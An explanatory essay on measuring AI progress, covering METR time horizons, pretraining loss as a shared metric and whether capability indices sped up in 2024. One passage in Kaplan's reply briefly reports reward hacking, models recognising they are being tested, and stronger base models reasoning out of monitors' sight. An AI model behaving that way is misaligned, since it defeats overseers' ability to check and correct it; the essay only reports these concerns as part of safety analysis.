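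The value a company gains from a model with a longer horizon depends on how the company's work divides into tasks and on the cost of finding and repairing failures. For example, a model with a slope of 0.6 might be used by two companies with the same wage bill as its horizon rises from 8 hours to 16. If the first company's work consists entirely of one-hour tasks, the model's success rate there rises from 86% to 92%, a useful but small improvement. If the second company has only 16-hour tasks, the success rate rises from 35% to 50%. The model's value does not simply double with its horizon at either company.

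The horizon also leaves out what the model costs to run. In a July 2026 survey in METR's *Notes*, Tom Cunningham reviews ways to compare agents with people as spending on the agents changes. An employer choosing between a model and a person would need such a comparison as well as the horizon.

METR makes narrower claims for the measure than many people who cite it do. It says that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can automate jobs, or even do everything a person can do in eight hours. The human times are closer to those of a new hire or a freelancer than to those of someone who already knows the project. Unlike most jobs, the tasks are well specified and scored automatically, so how far progress on them carries over to ordinary jobs is a separate empirical question. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but at different levels, and it expects horizons across all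 economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude.

### Ord's constant failure rate

The curve that METR fits describes how success falls with length, but doesn't explain why. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple mechanism, in which an agent has a constant chance of making a fatal mistake in each minute of a task (measured in human time). It completes the task only if it avoids such a mistake throughout. Its chance of success then halves with every additional stretch of length h, much as a radioactive substance decays:

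probability of success = 2^(−t / h)

This is the 20-step task from the debate about scoring rules, with minutes in place of steps. For a model with a 50% horizon of one hour, it gives different predictions from a METR curve with a slope of 0.6:

| Task length | METR's curve | Constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 97% | 99% |
| 15 minutes | 77% | 84% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 23% | 6% |
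| 8 hours | 14% | 0.4% |

Ord's model has only one adjustable number, so any AI system's 80% horizon should be 32% of its 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon about a seventieth of its 50% horizon. Horizons at every success rate should also double at the same speed. METR has found very similar trends at 50% and 80%, but METR's own curve also predicts this if its slope stays the same across AI systems.

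The ratios of 80% to 50% horizons fit a constant failure rate less well. At a constant rate, GPT-5's 50% horizon of 137 minutes would imply an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, but METR estimated 25. o3's 50% horizon of 92 minutes would imply an 80% horizon of 30, but the estimate was 20. From Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon grew by a factor of about 2.5 and the 80% horizon by only 1.4, when both should have grown by the same factor. No single comparison is decisive, because the uncertainty intervals are wide and METR takes the 80% figure from a fitted curve. But all three suggest that success falls more gradually with task length than it would at a constant failure rate.

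A mixture of easy and hard tasks could explain this. Suppose the agent's failure rate gives it a 30-minute horizon on half the tasks and a four-hour horizon on the other half. Its average success would be 55% on one-hour tasks and 13% on eight-hour tasks. A single constant failure rate that matched the 55% would predict less than 1% success at eight hours. Almost all the long tasks the agent completes come from the easier half.

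GPT-5's results show that tasks of similar length do vary this much. If each task had a 50% chance of success, GPT-5 would get the same result in all six runs on only about 3% of tasks, but it did so on roughly two thirds. Ord's mechanism could therefore still hold within each task, even though it does not describe the average.

The failure rate may also change as an agent works. An agent that notices and repairs its mistakes would fail less often later on than its early error rate suggests. Ord observed that people's success falls more slowly with task length than his model predicts, perhaps because they correct themselves. In experiments by Sinha and colleagues, however, some models became less accurate per step after seeing their own earlier errors. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know when in each attempt the fatal mistake occurred, which METR's overall success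 rates don't show.

### Why horizons might grow faster than exponentially

Some forecasters expect each doubling of the horizon to take less time than the last. Their main argument is that the skills needed for long tasks are general. Going from a one-minute task to a one-hour task may require learning to plan, keep notes and check one's work, but someone who can run a six-month project already has most of the skills for a year-long one. An AI that could plan and correct errors well enough might be able to do tasks of any length.

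We can work through this argument using Ord's model. Suppose an agent makes an average of one mistake an hour that would end the task if left uncaught, but it catches some of these mistakes in time.

| Share of mistakes caught | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| 80% | 3.5 hours |
| 85% | 4.6 hours |
| 90% | 6.9 hours |
| 95% | 13.9 hours |
| 100% | No limit |

If the share of mistakes caught starts at 80% and rises by 5 points a year, the horizon grows by a third in the first year and by half in the second, doubles in the third, and becomes infinite in the fourth, when every mistake is caught. The horizon therefore grows superexponentially even though the share rises at a constant rate.

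However, the conclusion depends on what steady improvement means. Developers might instead halve the share of missed mistakes every year, from 20% to 10%, then to 5% and 2.5%. The horizon would then double every year, with no acceleration, and would never become infinite. The last few mistakes may well be the hardest to catch, since every earlier method missed them. Long tasks also give developers less to learn from, because each attempt costs more and takes longer to give a result.

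If the first doubling takes seven months and each later one takes just 10% less time than the one before, the time horizon would become infinite after 70 months. Although no one can complete an infinite amount of work, an infinite horizon is more plausible than it sounds, because it would only mean that an agent's success rate stayed at or above 50% on tasks of any length that people can do.

METR tested for this kind of growth in the March 2025 paper. It compared how well an exponential and a hyperbola, a curve that rises to infinity at a particular date, fitted results from models released between early 2019 and March 2025. The exponential fitted much better. That is evidence against a long-running hyperbolic trend, but not against one that began later. The test could also miss gently superexponential growth, which looks almost exponential over a few doublings.

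AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025, included a superexponential forecast for the 80% horizon that did badly in its first year. A commenter on tdo's post read the forecast as reaching four hours by the end of 2025, but GPT-5 had managed 25 minutes in August. To catch up, another model would have needed almost ten times GPT-5's horizon within five months.

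## Can error in predicting text serve as the measure?

Pretraining loss is a base model's average error in predicting unseen text. Unlike benchmark indices and time horizons, it doesn't need a steady supply of harder benchmarks or longer tasks. Developers measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, and before later stages such as reinforcement learning turn the base model into an assistant or reasoning model.

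### From probabilities to loss

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in a text, a base model gives every possible next token a probability. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". An evaluator gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The evaluator does this for every token to be predicted, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and averages the results:

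loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Suppose the model gave "really" a probability of 25%, "like" 80% and "chocolate" 50%. The three errors are 1.39, 0.22 and 0.69, and the loss is their average, 0.77. Perplexity is e raised to that power, or 2.15. This means the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing each token from 2.15 equally likely ones. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1. The loss is also called "log-perplexity" or "cross-entropy loss".

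The loss also measures how well a model can compress text. An efficient code uses one bit for a token with a probability of 1/2 and three bits for a token with a probability of 1/8, so a better predictor can store the same text in less space. A loss of 0.77 corresponds to 1.1 bits per token.

Loss is therefore a ratio scale for prediction error, with a true zero and a familiar unit. It needs no link function or human timings. But like minutes of working time, it measures capability only if we assume a particular relationship between the two.

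### Loss and computation

Loss falls in a regular way as developers use more computation, and researchers describe the pattern with formulas called scaling laws. In a common form,

loss = E + A / C^a

where C is the computation used in training, and researchers estimate A, a and E from earlier training runs. E is a floor that no model can get below, because text is never fully predictable. The person in Raschka's sentence might have liked cheese.

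Suppose the floor is 0.5 and a hundredfold increase in computation halves the rest of the loss:

| Computation | Loss | Fall from previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | |
| 100 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 10,000 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.55 | 0.05 |

If computation grows by the same factor every year, the yearly fall in loss gets smaller. A faster fall means that computation is growing much faster than before, training methods have improved, or the measurement has changed.

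### Why equal drops need not be equal gains

Loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens have little to do with the abilities people care about. Suppose one token in every hundred depends on understanding an algorithm, and a new model raises the probability of the right token there from 1% to 90%. Its loss falls by 0.045. Another model is no better on that token but gets slightly better at predicting brackets and variable names. If its probability of the right token on the other 99 rises from 60% to just under 63%, its loss falls by the same amount.

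The relationship can also change as loss falls, as it did for the exam scores, which began to improve only below a certain loss. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* concludes that we cannot predict every ability of lower-loss models by extrapolating from higher-loss ones. Near the floor, even a tiny drop in loss might matter a great deal.

Lewis compares loss to human reaction time, which is related to intelligence, but not linearly. A 20-millisecond difference in reaction time doesn't correspond to a fixed difference in intelligence. Similarly, we can't use a model's loss to predict what it will be able to do until somebody has tested models with that loss.

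### Pachocki's case for a shared metric

Developers have usually kept their losses secret. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's figures for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that the many techniques in modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from one simpler process: training a compressor on a very large dataset. If so, progress in compression should be central to any account of progress in AI.

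He proposes that developers compare their models by loss and use it in shared safety standards. Companies could adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and each could promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology publication, lists his reasons for choosing loss. Loss sums up broad ability in one number, saturates less easily than benchmarks, and can warn of abilities that nobody has tested for yet. Developers can also measure it before they begin reinforcement learning, which may carry its own risks.

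OpenAI measured all the models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, reached 0.761, and an unreleased model from the same month reached 0.732. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and that OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70.

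That expectation is plausible, but it doesn't come from the scale. OpenAI learned what a model at 0.76 could do by testing one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, responded that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on the scale.

### The break in February 2026

Two days after OpenAI published its figures, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to them in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. They left the unreleased model out of the fit. METR puts the speed-up at four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

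The break matters for forecasts. OpenAI would get from 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months at the faster rate, but would take almost a year and a half at the slower one.

Because the slope changes abruptly in early 2026 rather than gradually, the change appears under any reasonable rescaling of the loss, though its size varies. If we convert METR's two lines from loss to perplexity, the second is still about six times as steep as the first. If we instead assume that loss can't fall below 0.6 and measure the percentage rate at which the remaining error shrinks, that rate rises about tenfold.

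The measurement is less certain. Toby Ord, who proposed the constant failure rate, worried that the curve's shape might be an artefact. Zvi Mowshowitz doubts this in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on his blog Don't Worry About the Vase, but notes that OpenAI admits its sample of code is small.

Mowshowitz also raises the concern that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that its figures may not correct for this. Suppose a passage has 1,000 tokens and a model's total error on it is 900, which gives a loss of 0.90 per token. If a new system divides the same passage into 900 longer tokens and the total error stays the same, the loss rises to 1.00, even though the model predicts the passage equally well. Dividing the total error by the number of characters would avoid the problem. A change like this could have hidden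 some progress around 2024, making the earlier slope look too flat. It could not explain the steep fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed its tokens again.

Another possibility is that OpenAI's newer models were trained on more code. Raschka lists the share of code in the training data among the unglamorous choices that may still bring gains. A larger share would probably lower the loss on OpenAI's code more than the loss on novels or medical papers. Measuring the same 13 models on several kinds of text would show how much of the break is specific to code.

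Raschka would also like the losses plotted against training computation instead of dates. Outsiders could then tell whether OpenAI had used more computation or had found methods that achieved a lower loss with the same amount.

### Was OpenAI catching up?

In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw thinks that mostly public information can explain the break. gw thinks OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then solved the problem. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In gw's account, OpenAI could then apply all the ordinary improvements its researchers had accumulated and use its increased computing power. gw estimates that five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2. That is long enough for a very large training run, which outsiders usually estimate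 takes three to four months.

gw doesn't claim that this is definitely true, but calls it "the null hypothesis to beat" and criticises METR for leaving it out.

OpenAI's figures fit this account well. Loss fell by about 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, released no more than about a year apart, then by less than 0.01 over the two years from GPT-4 to o3. METR's slower line averages the quick early fall and the long flat stretch. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, loss fell by about 0.04 a year, only half as fast as between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Over the whole period, the flat stretch is as unusual as the steep fall that followed it.

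Anthropic's loss curve is a useful comparison with OpenAI's. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's losses on December 4. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, says that METR then updated its analysis and found that Anthropic's loss also seemed to fall faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. METR suggested that this was partly because OpenAI's loss had been fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's had kept falling.

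A rough calculation from the figures in 机器之心 supports this. The loss of Anthropic's models fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, or about 0.020 a year. An unreleased model from November had a loss of 0.225, which makes the rate since April about 0.043 a year, roughly twice as fast. But this compares release dates with the date of an internal model, and released models also exist inside a company before their release. In August, Anthropic already had an internal model with a loss of 0.238, while Claude Fable 5.1, released that month, had a loss of 0.248.

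OpenAI and Anthropic each measured their models on their own text, so their numbers aren't directly comparable. Anthropic's losses are about a third as large as OpenAI's, but this doesn't mean that Claude predicts text three times as well. Only the shapes of the curves are comparable, and even those could depend on the text.

The evidence therefore suggests that catching up is at least a large part of the explanation. Better methods, some of them found with AI's help, may also have contributed. If OpenAI was mainly catching up, its loss should soon start to fall more slowly again. Pachocki thinks the opposite could happen, with many fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

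### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He also prefers it to training computation, which has become a poor guide to what a model can do because methods have improved so quickly. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's SB 53.

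His main objection to using loss as a limit is that it ignores reinforcement learning. 机器之心 gives the figures from his charts, which set each model's loss beside its score on Anthropic's index, the AECI:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
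| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |

The index rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3 while loss fell by only 0.002, and by 27 points from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra while loss fell by 0.141. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower on the index, so a limit set between their losses would have stopped the weaker model and allowed the stronger one.

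The AECI is an imperfect measure of capability because it relies partly on internal tests and compares Claude models at their best internal settings with OpenAI models at public ones. The difference in settings can't explain the gap between GPT-4.5 and o3, though, because both are OpenAI models. The index would have to be badly wrong for their true order to be the reverse.

Kaplan's second objection is that developers could make their loss look worse while giving up almost nothing. Under a limit, a company benefits from appearing less advanced than it is. Developers normally shrink a model's learning steps towards the end of pretraining, which lowers its loss, and they could do less of this. They could also train partly on a different objective, or let the format of the test text differ from what the model has learned. The finished model might be just as good after reinforcement learning.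 Customers pay for performance on real tasks rather than for low loss, so a company that wanted a lower benchmark score would have to sell a worse product or lie about its results.

This objection concerns future limits. It casts little doubt on the figures that OpenAI and Anthropic have published, because neither company was under a limit when it trained the models those figures describe.

The third objection is about safety. If developers can't improve pretraining, they may apply more reinforcement learning to smaller base models. Kaplan thinks this could be riskier, because Anthropic uses thousands of training environments, and a reward mistake in even one can teach a model to chase scores or misbehave. In Anthropic's automated audits of four recent models, misaligned behaviour was less common in those with stronger base models. On a scale where lower is better, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored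 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67.

Kaplan describes this evidence as preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely of the four to recognise that it was being tested, which may have improved its behaviour. Stronger base models also pose a risk, because they can do more reasoning without writing it down for monitors to read. Kaplan accepts this but expects the models used as monitors to improve too.

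The two scientists disagree less than this exchange suggests. Pachocki proposed limits based on loss and other measurements, and he acknowledges in his post that written-out reasoning doesn't reduce a model's loss. Kaplan wants to keep loss as an early warning alongside measures of the finished model.

### Why the indices didn't break

If loss even partly reflects intelligence, a sevenfold speed-up in its improvement should produce some change in the capability indices. METR found no break at that time in either the ECI or its own index, the MCI.

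On December 5, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR published a possible explanation, which Techkoll summarises. Models differ both in how well they predict the next token and in how effectively they use many output tokens to work through a problem. Progress in the second skill can raise benchmark scores while loss hardly changes. The ECI and MCI let models use output tokens flexibly, so each reflects both skills. The researchers think the balance between the two skills has varied over time in OpenAI's models.

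Suppose that until early 2026, better use of tokens added 13 points a year to an index and better prediction added 1. If each then added 7, loss would fall much faster, but the index would still rise by 14 points a year.

This is still a hypothesis. METR reviews such notes less than its reports, and they don't necessarily represent the organisation's views. The explanation also depends on a coincidence, that gains from using tokens slowed at about the same time as gains from prediction sped up. That could happen if OpenAI moved staff and computing power from work on using tokens to work on prediction, but nobody outside the company can check.

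Researchers could test the hypothesis by running the same models on benchmarks without letting them reason first. If it is right, scores should start rising faster in early 2026, because they would depend only on the first skill. OpenAI has found that models can do more tasks without written reasoning as their loss falls. This gives the hypothesis some support, but it doesn't establish that the improvement sped up at the right time or by enough.

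## Did progress speed up in 2024?

On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the frontier began rising about twice as fast in 2024. Epoch AI first measured this with 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, 17 of which had the highest score when they came out. It fitted a line with one bend to those 17, trying 5,000 dates for the bend. The best fit put the bend at 8 April 2024, with the frontier rising 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it.

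A line with a bend always fits at least as well as a straight one because it has more adjustable numbers, so Epoch AI compared the two using criteria that penalise extra numbers. One of these, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), favoured the bend by about 5.7 to 1. When Epoch AI resampled the 17 models 2,000 times, the bent line had the better BIC in about 80% of the samples. This is decent evidence that the rate of progress changed, but the size and date of the change are uncertain. The 90% intervals run from 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up and from March 2023 to August 2024 for its date.

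Epoch AI later replaced the bend with two lines. One runs through ten record-setting non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and rises by 6 points a year. The other runs through 13 reasoning models, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and rises by 14 points a year. Both analyses used an older method of fitting the index that predates the Bayesian version Barry describes.

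### How often would the method raise a false alarm?

Ho and colleagues used simulations to test whether the method behind the ECI could detect a speed-up. A typical run had 600 simulated models and 30 benchmarks. The models' capability began to rise twice as fast in 2027, while the benchmarks got harder at a constant rate. The researchers scored each model on a random quarter of the benchmarks, estimated capability from the scores alone, and fitted a line with one bend to the estimates for the best models. They counted a speed-up as detected if the second slope was steep enough compared with the first.

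With moderate noise in the data, the method detected a doubling within two to three months. More noise could make detection take about four times as long, while the size of the speed-up made little difference.

The method also raised many false alarms. When capability rose at a constant rate, it still reported a speed-up 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% of the time depending on the noise and the period covered. Even if it never missed a real speed-up, an alarm should therefore multiply the odds that one had happened by only about 2.6. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method to flag possible changes for further investigation.

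On the real data, they found a break in April 2024, after which capability rose 1.95 times as fast, just short of the doubling they required for a detection. When they included the sparser data from before 2023, they found a speed-up of about 1.7 times in mid-2024.

### Four measures and eight curves

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, is a more thorough test. It compares how well different curves would have predicted later results on four measures:

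- the ECI, with GPT-3.5 added to extend it back to March 2022
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, from version 1.1
- a mathematics index, which Epoch AI built from individual questions on several tests, including FrontierMath
- an index built from results on WeirdML

On the second measure, a straight line means exponential growth in minutes.

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. In the formulas below, y is the measure, t is time in years, and the other letters are numbers to estimate.

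| Curve | Formula | Yearly rate of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Single straight line | y = a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines, one for each kind of model | Can jump, then settle at a new constant rate |
| Piecewise linear | One line, or two that change at a single date | Constant, or changes once |
| Log-augmented linear | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises, but more and more slowly |
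| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount every year |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Keeps rising |
| Exponential | y = a + b × e^(ct) | Rises by the same percentage every year |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at time t₀ |

Epoch AI prepared the data in four ways to check that the result didn't depend on which models it counted. The first used only models that set a record on release, and the second used only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The third and fourth used the best score available on each day. The third held that score flat between records, while the fourth joined the records with straight lines, which prevents a burst of small releases from looking like faster progress.

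Epoch AI then tested how well each curve would have forecast later results. It fitted the curve to the earliest few data points, predicted the results for the next six months, and measured the error. It then added one more data point and repeated the process until it had used all the data. It measured error as the root mean square of the misses, which gives large misses extra weight. For example, if a curve predicts scores of 140 and 143 and the actual scores are 142 and 147, it misses by 2 and 4 points and its error is 3.2.

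Progress sped up on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Separate trends for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted all three measures best. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning ones. These conclusions held for all four ways of preparing the data.

Epoch AI checked whether the ranking of the curves changed when it removed data points one at a time, or a tenth of the data at a time for the daily versions. For any single measure, several other superlinear curves did almost as well as the best one, so the study could not give a precise growth rate. The split also benefits from hindsight, since a forecaster in early 2024 would not have known to draw a separate line for reasoning models.

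Epoch AI warns that the speed-up may not be general. The three measures that show a speed-up mostly cover programming and mathematics, two skills that developers have deliberately tried to improve. Software can check answers in both, so they are well suited to reinforcement learning. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have accelerated as much.

### Why the bend comes before the first reasoning models

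OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini in September 2024, five months after the bend that Epoch AI first found. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a LessWrong post, describes the same puzzle in METR's data, where the bend also seems to come before these models. The post fits a line with one bend to the record-setting models many times, each time leaving out a random fifth of them. Half of the estimated dates fell between February and May 2024, though a few were as early as the start of 2023. Epoch AI's first analysis dated the bend in METR's series to October 2024, so the date is unclear even within one series.

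Part of the explanation is that these methods force the two lines to meet. In September 2024, Epoch AI's line for reasoning models was already about 4.7 points above its line for other models. Extended backwards, the lines cross in February 2024. A method that allows a bend but no jump would therefore tend to date the change several months too early.

But non-reasoning models also seem to have improved faster in 2024. The table shows the highest ECI score in mid-March of each year, using Epoch AI's September 2026 data.

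| March | Best model | ECI | Gain over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 126.2 | |
| 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 126.5 | 0.3 |
| 2025 | o1 | 142.7 | 16.2 |
| 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 158.6 | 15.9 |

Progress almost stopped in the year after GPT-4. Over the next year, the best non-reasoning score rose by 11 points, from 126.5 for Claude 3 Opus to 137.6 for GPT-4.5. The average of 6 points a year for non-reasoning models therefore combines a nearly flat year with a fast one. The flat year may be partly due to measurement error, because GPT-4's 90% interval runs from 121 to 130. In Epoch AI's older data, the frontier had risen by about 7 points in the year before GPT-4.

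Non-reasoning models were improving too, according to METR's original estimates. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a horizon of 30 minutes, compared with 22 minutes for the reasoning model o1-preview. One reader of the LessWrong post suggested that Anthropic had already used reinforcement learning to improve the model's coding, without training it to write out long chains of reasoning.

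Epoch AI acknowledges that its division is imperfect. Over the same few months, developers began to use more reinforcement learning, and models began to write out their reasoning and use more computation to answer. Trend lines alone can't separate the effects of these changes.

### Why WeirdML shows no break

A single straight line predicted best on the fourth measure, *WeirdML*. According to its project page, the benchmark tests whether a model can understand an unfamiliar dataset and design a suitable machine-learning system for it. Software scores the results, so ease of checking alone cannot explain why WeirdML differs from the other measures.

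Epoch AI suggests that this is because WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, conditions that developers have not focused on in their recent reinforcement learning. *Agentic WeirdML* gives that explanation some support. When models could work as agents, the average score rose by 11.5 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 3.3 for GPT-5.5, mainly because they did well more consistently. The usual set-up therefore understates what these models can do. But both date from April 2026, so to find out whether the set-up hides a break in 2024, someone would have to test models from 2023 and 2024 as agents too.

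The lack of older data could also explain the result, since Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models. In *WeirdML Time Horizons*, the benchmark's creator, Håvard Tveit Ihle, used language models to estimate how long the tasks would take people. He found that the time horizon doubled about every five months, with no change in the trend in early 2024, but his data included only a couple of models from before then.

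An earlier comparison, *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, describes something closer to a jump. On WeirdML, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were significantly better than GPT-4, but o1-preview and other reasoning models then scored far higher than both Claude models. The comparison describes these results without testing them statistically, so WeirdML is weak evidence against a general speed-up.

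### Could new tests have created the break?

Changing the tests at one date can create an abrupt change in a trend's slope, which smoothly stretching the scale cannot do. Lewis argues that this may have happened in 2024. Many new benchmarks appeared at about the same time as reasoning models, and most of them tested mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. If newer benchmarks test the skills that newer models are best at, an index that combines those benchmarks will rise faster.

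Suppose models' knowledge improves by a constant 5 points a year and their reasoning by a constant 17. If knowledge makes up three quarters of an index and reasoning the rest, the index rises by 8 points a year. If new benchmarks then raise reasoning's share to three quarters, the index rises by 14 points a year. The index shows a break much like the one Epoch AI found, although neither ability is improving any faster.

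Lewis checked whether the ECI had tilted towards reasoning by comparing its estimates of discrimination for newer and older benchmarks. If it had, he would expect the newer benchmarks to have higher discrimination, because they would separate reasoning models more sharply. Benchmarks released from 2024 onwards had, on average, about 1.5 times the discrimination of older ones, and about twice as much when he removed the penalty that keeps the estimates from becoming extreme.

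He makes a similar argument about METR's time horizon. The easiest quarter or so of METR's tasks are single steps in software work, while most of the others are longer and have many steps. As in the 20-step example, a small improvement on each step can greatly improve a model's chance of completing a long task. Scores should therefore rise faster once models have mastered the short tasks and begun to improve on the longer ones.

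This matters because the time horizon closely follows the share of tasks a model completes. By Lewis's calculation, each additional 6% of tasks corresponds to about one doubling of the horizon. Suppose steady progress adds 6 percentage points a year while models are working through the short tasks, and 12 a year after that. The doubling time would fall from twelve months to six even though underlying progress had not sped up.

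METR's series does bend at about the point where the short tasks run out. Lewis notes that METR's original paper also found a steeper trend using only the longer set of tasks. In another check, changing all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to successes lowered its estimated horizon by about a quarter. More successes should not lower a model's estimated horizon, so METR's single curve evidently does not suit both short and long tasks.

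If Lewis is right, the ECI and the time horizon are not independent evidence of a speed-up, because both moved to tests of reasoning as reasoning models arrived. He admits the data are far from conclusive. Newer benchmarks may be more discriminating, in which case the ECI could be correcting for this and measuring a real speed-up. The difference in discrimination may also come from the choice of models. Most test results come from recent models, which score so close to the ceiling on old benchmarks that discrimination is hard to estimate.

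Comparing models released at about the same time suggests that at least part of the jump is real. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on V3, less than a month later. V3 scored 133.1 on the ECI and R1 scored 139.7, a gap that changes in benchmarks over the years can't easily explain. However, benchmarks that favour reasoning could make the gap look larger than it would on a broader set of tests. A jump at one date also doesn't show that later progress was faster.

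The unevenness of METR's tasks also explains only some of the change. Models could quickly cross the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes, but rapid growth continued beyond it. In METR's original estimates, the horizon rose from 56 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in November, doubling about every four months. To explain this later growth as an artefact, one would have to show that METR's longer tasks also make steady progress look too fast.

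### Analyses that could settle the question

The most direct check would be to refit the ECI with the same benchmarks before and after 2024. Epoch AI's studies vary the models, the dates and the curves, but don't report how the break changes with the benchmarks held fixed.

| Analysis | Result that would favour an artefact | What researchers have done |
|---|---|---|
| Test old and new models on one fixed set of benchmarks | The break shrinks or disappears | WeirdML does this for one benchmark, with few old models |
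| Rate each model only on benchmarks older than the model | The break shrinks or disappears | Epoch AI's studies do not report this |
| Use only benchmarks with similar discrimination | The break shrinks or disappears | Epoch AI's studies do not report this |
| Leave out benchmarks at random | The break depends on a few benchmarks | Ho and colleagues did this 100 times, but reported only the overall rate of progress |
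| Fit METR's trend to the longer tasks alone | Growth was already fast before 2024 | METR found a steeper overall trend, which does not by itself date the change |

Across Ho and colleagues' random selections of benchmarks, capability rose by a median of 0.54 units a year, with most estimates between 0.43 and 0.64. The upward trend therefore doesn't depend on a few benchmarks, but the break in it still might. Ho and colleagues also compared benchmarks whose results developers publish with other benchmarks. Estimated capability was only 0.12 units higher on the published ones, a difference that could easily be chance. This suggests that selective reporting and tuning to popular tests did not inflate the scores much overall.

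A fixed set of tests is hard to assemble, because few benchmarks can measure both GPT-4 and the latest models. WeirdML covers the whole range, with the ECI's formula predicting scores of about 18% for GPT-4 and 91% for Claude Fable 5.2. WeirdML's straight line would be much stronger evidence if Ihle could add more models from 2022 and 2023, but developers have withdrawn some of them.

Lewis, the main critic of the evidence, guessed in a discussion of his essay that the speed-up would still appear if researchers assumed a different score curve. He also guessed that it would shrink only slightly if they used benchmarks older than the models.

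### One break or continuing acceleration?

The best score on the ECI rose by 13.4 points in the year after the first reasoning models and by about 12.5 in the year to September 2026. If the rate of progress had risen smoothly from 6 points a year in 2023 to 14 in 2025, it would have reached 18 in 2026. Epoch AI's latest analysis fits only straight lines to these data, so it doesn't rule out a gradual acceleration, but the yearly gains show no sign of one.

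The first score to cast doubt on the straight-line trend came in November 2026. Bogaart and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, higher than the earlier trend for reasoning models predicted. The score is about 6 points above the line and at the very top of the 90% prediction range, so this result alone does not establish a new trend.

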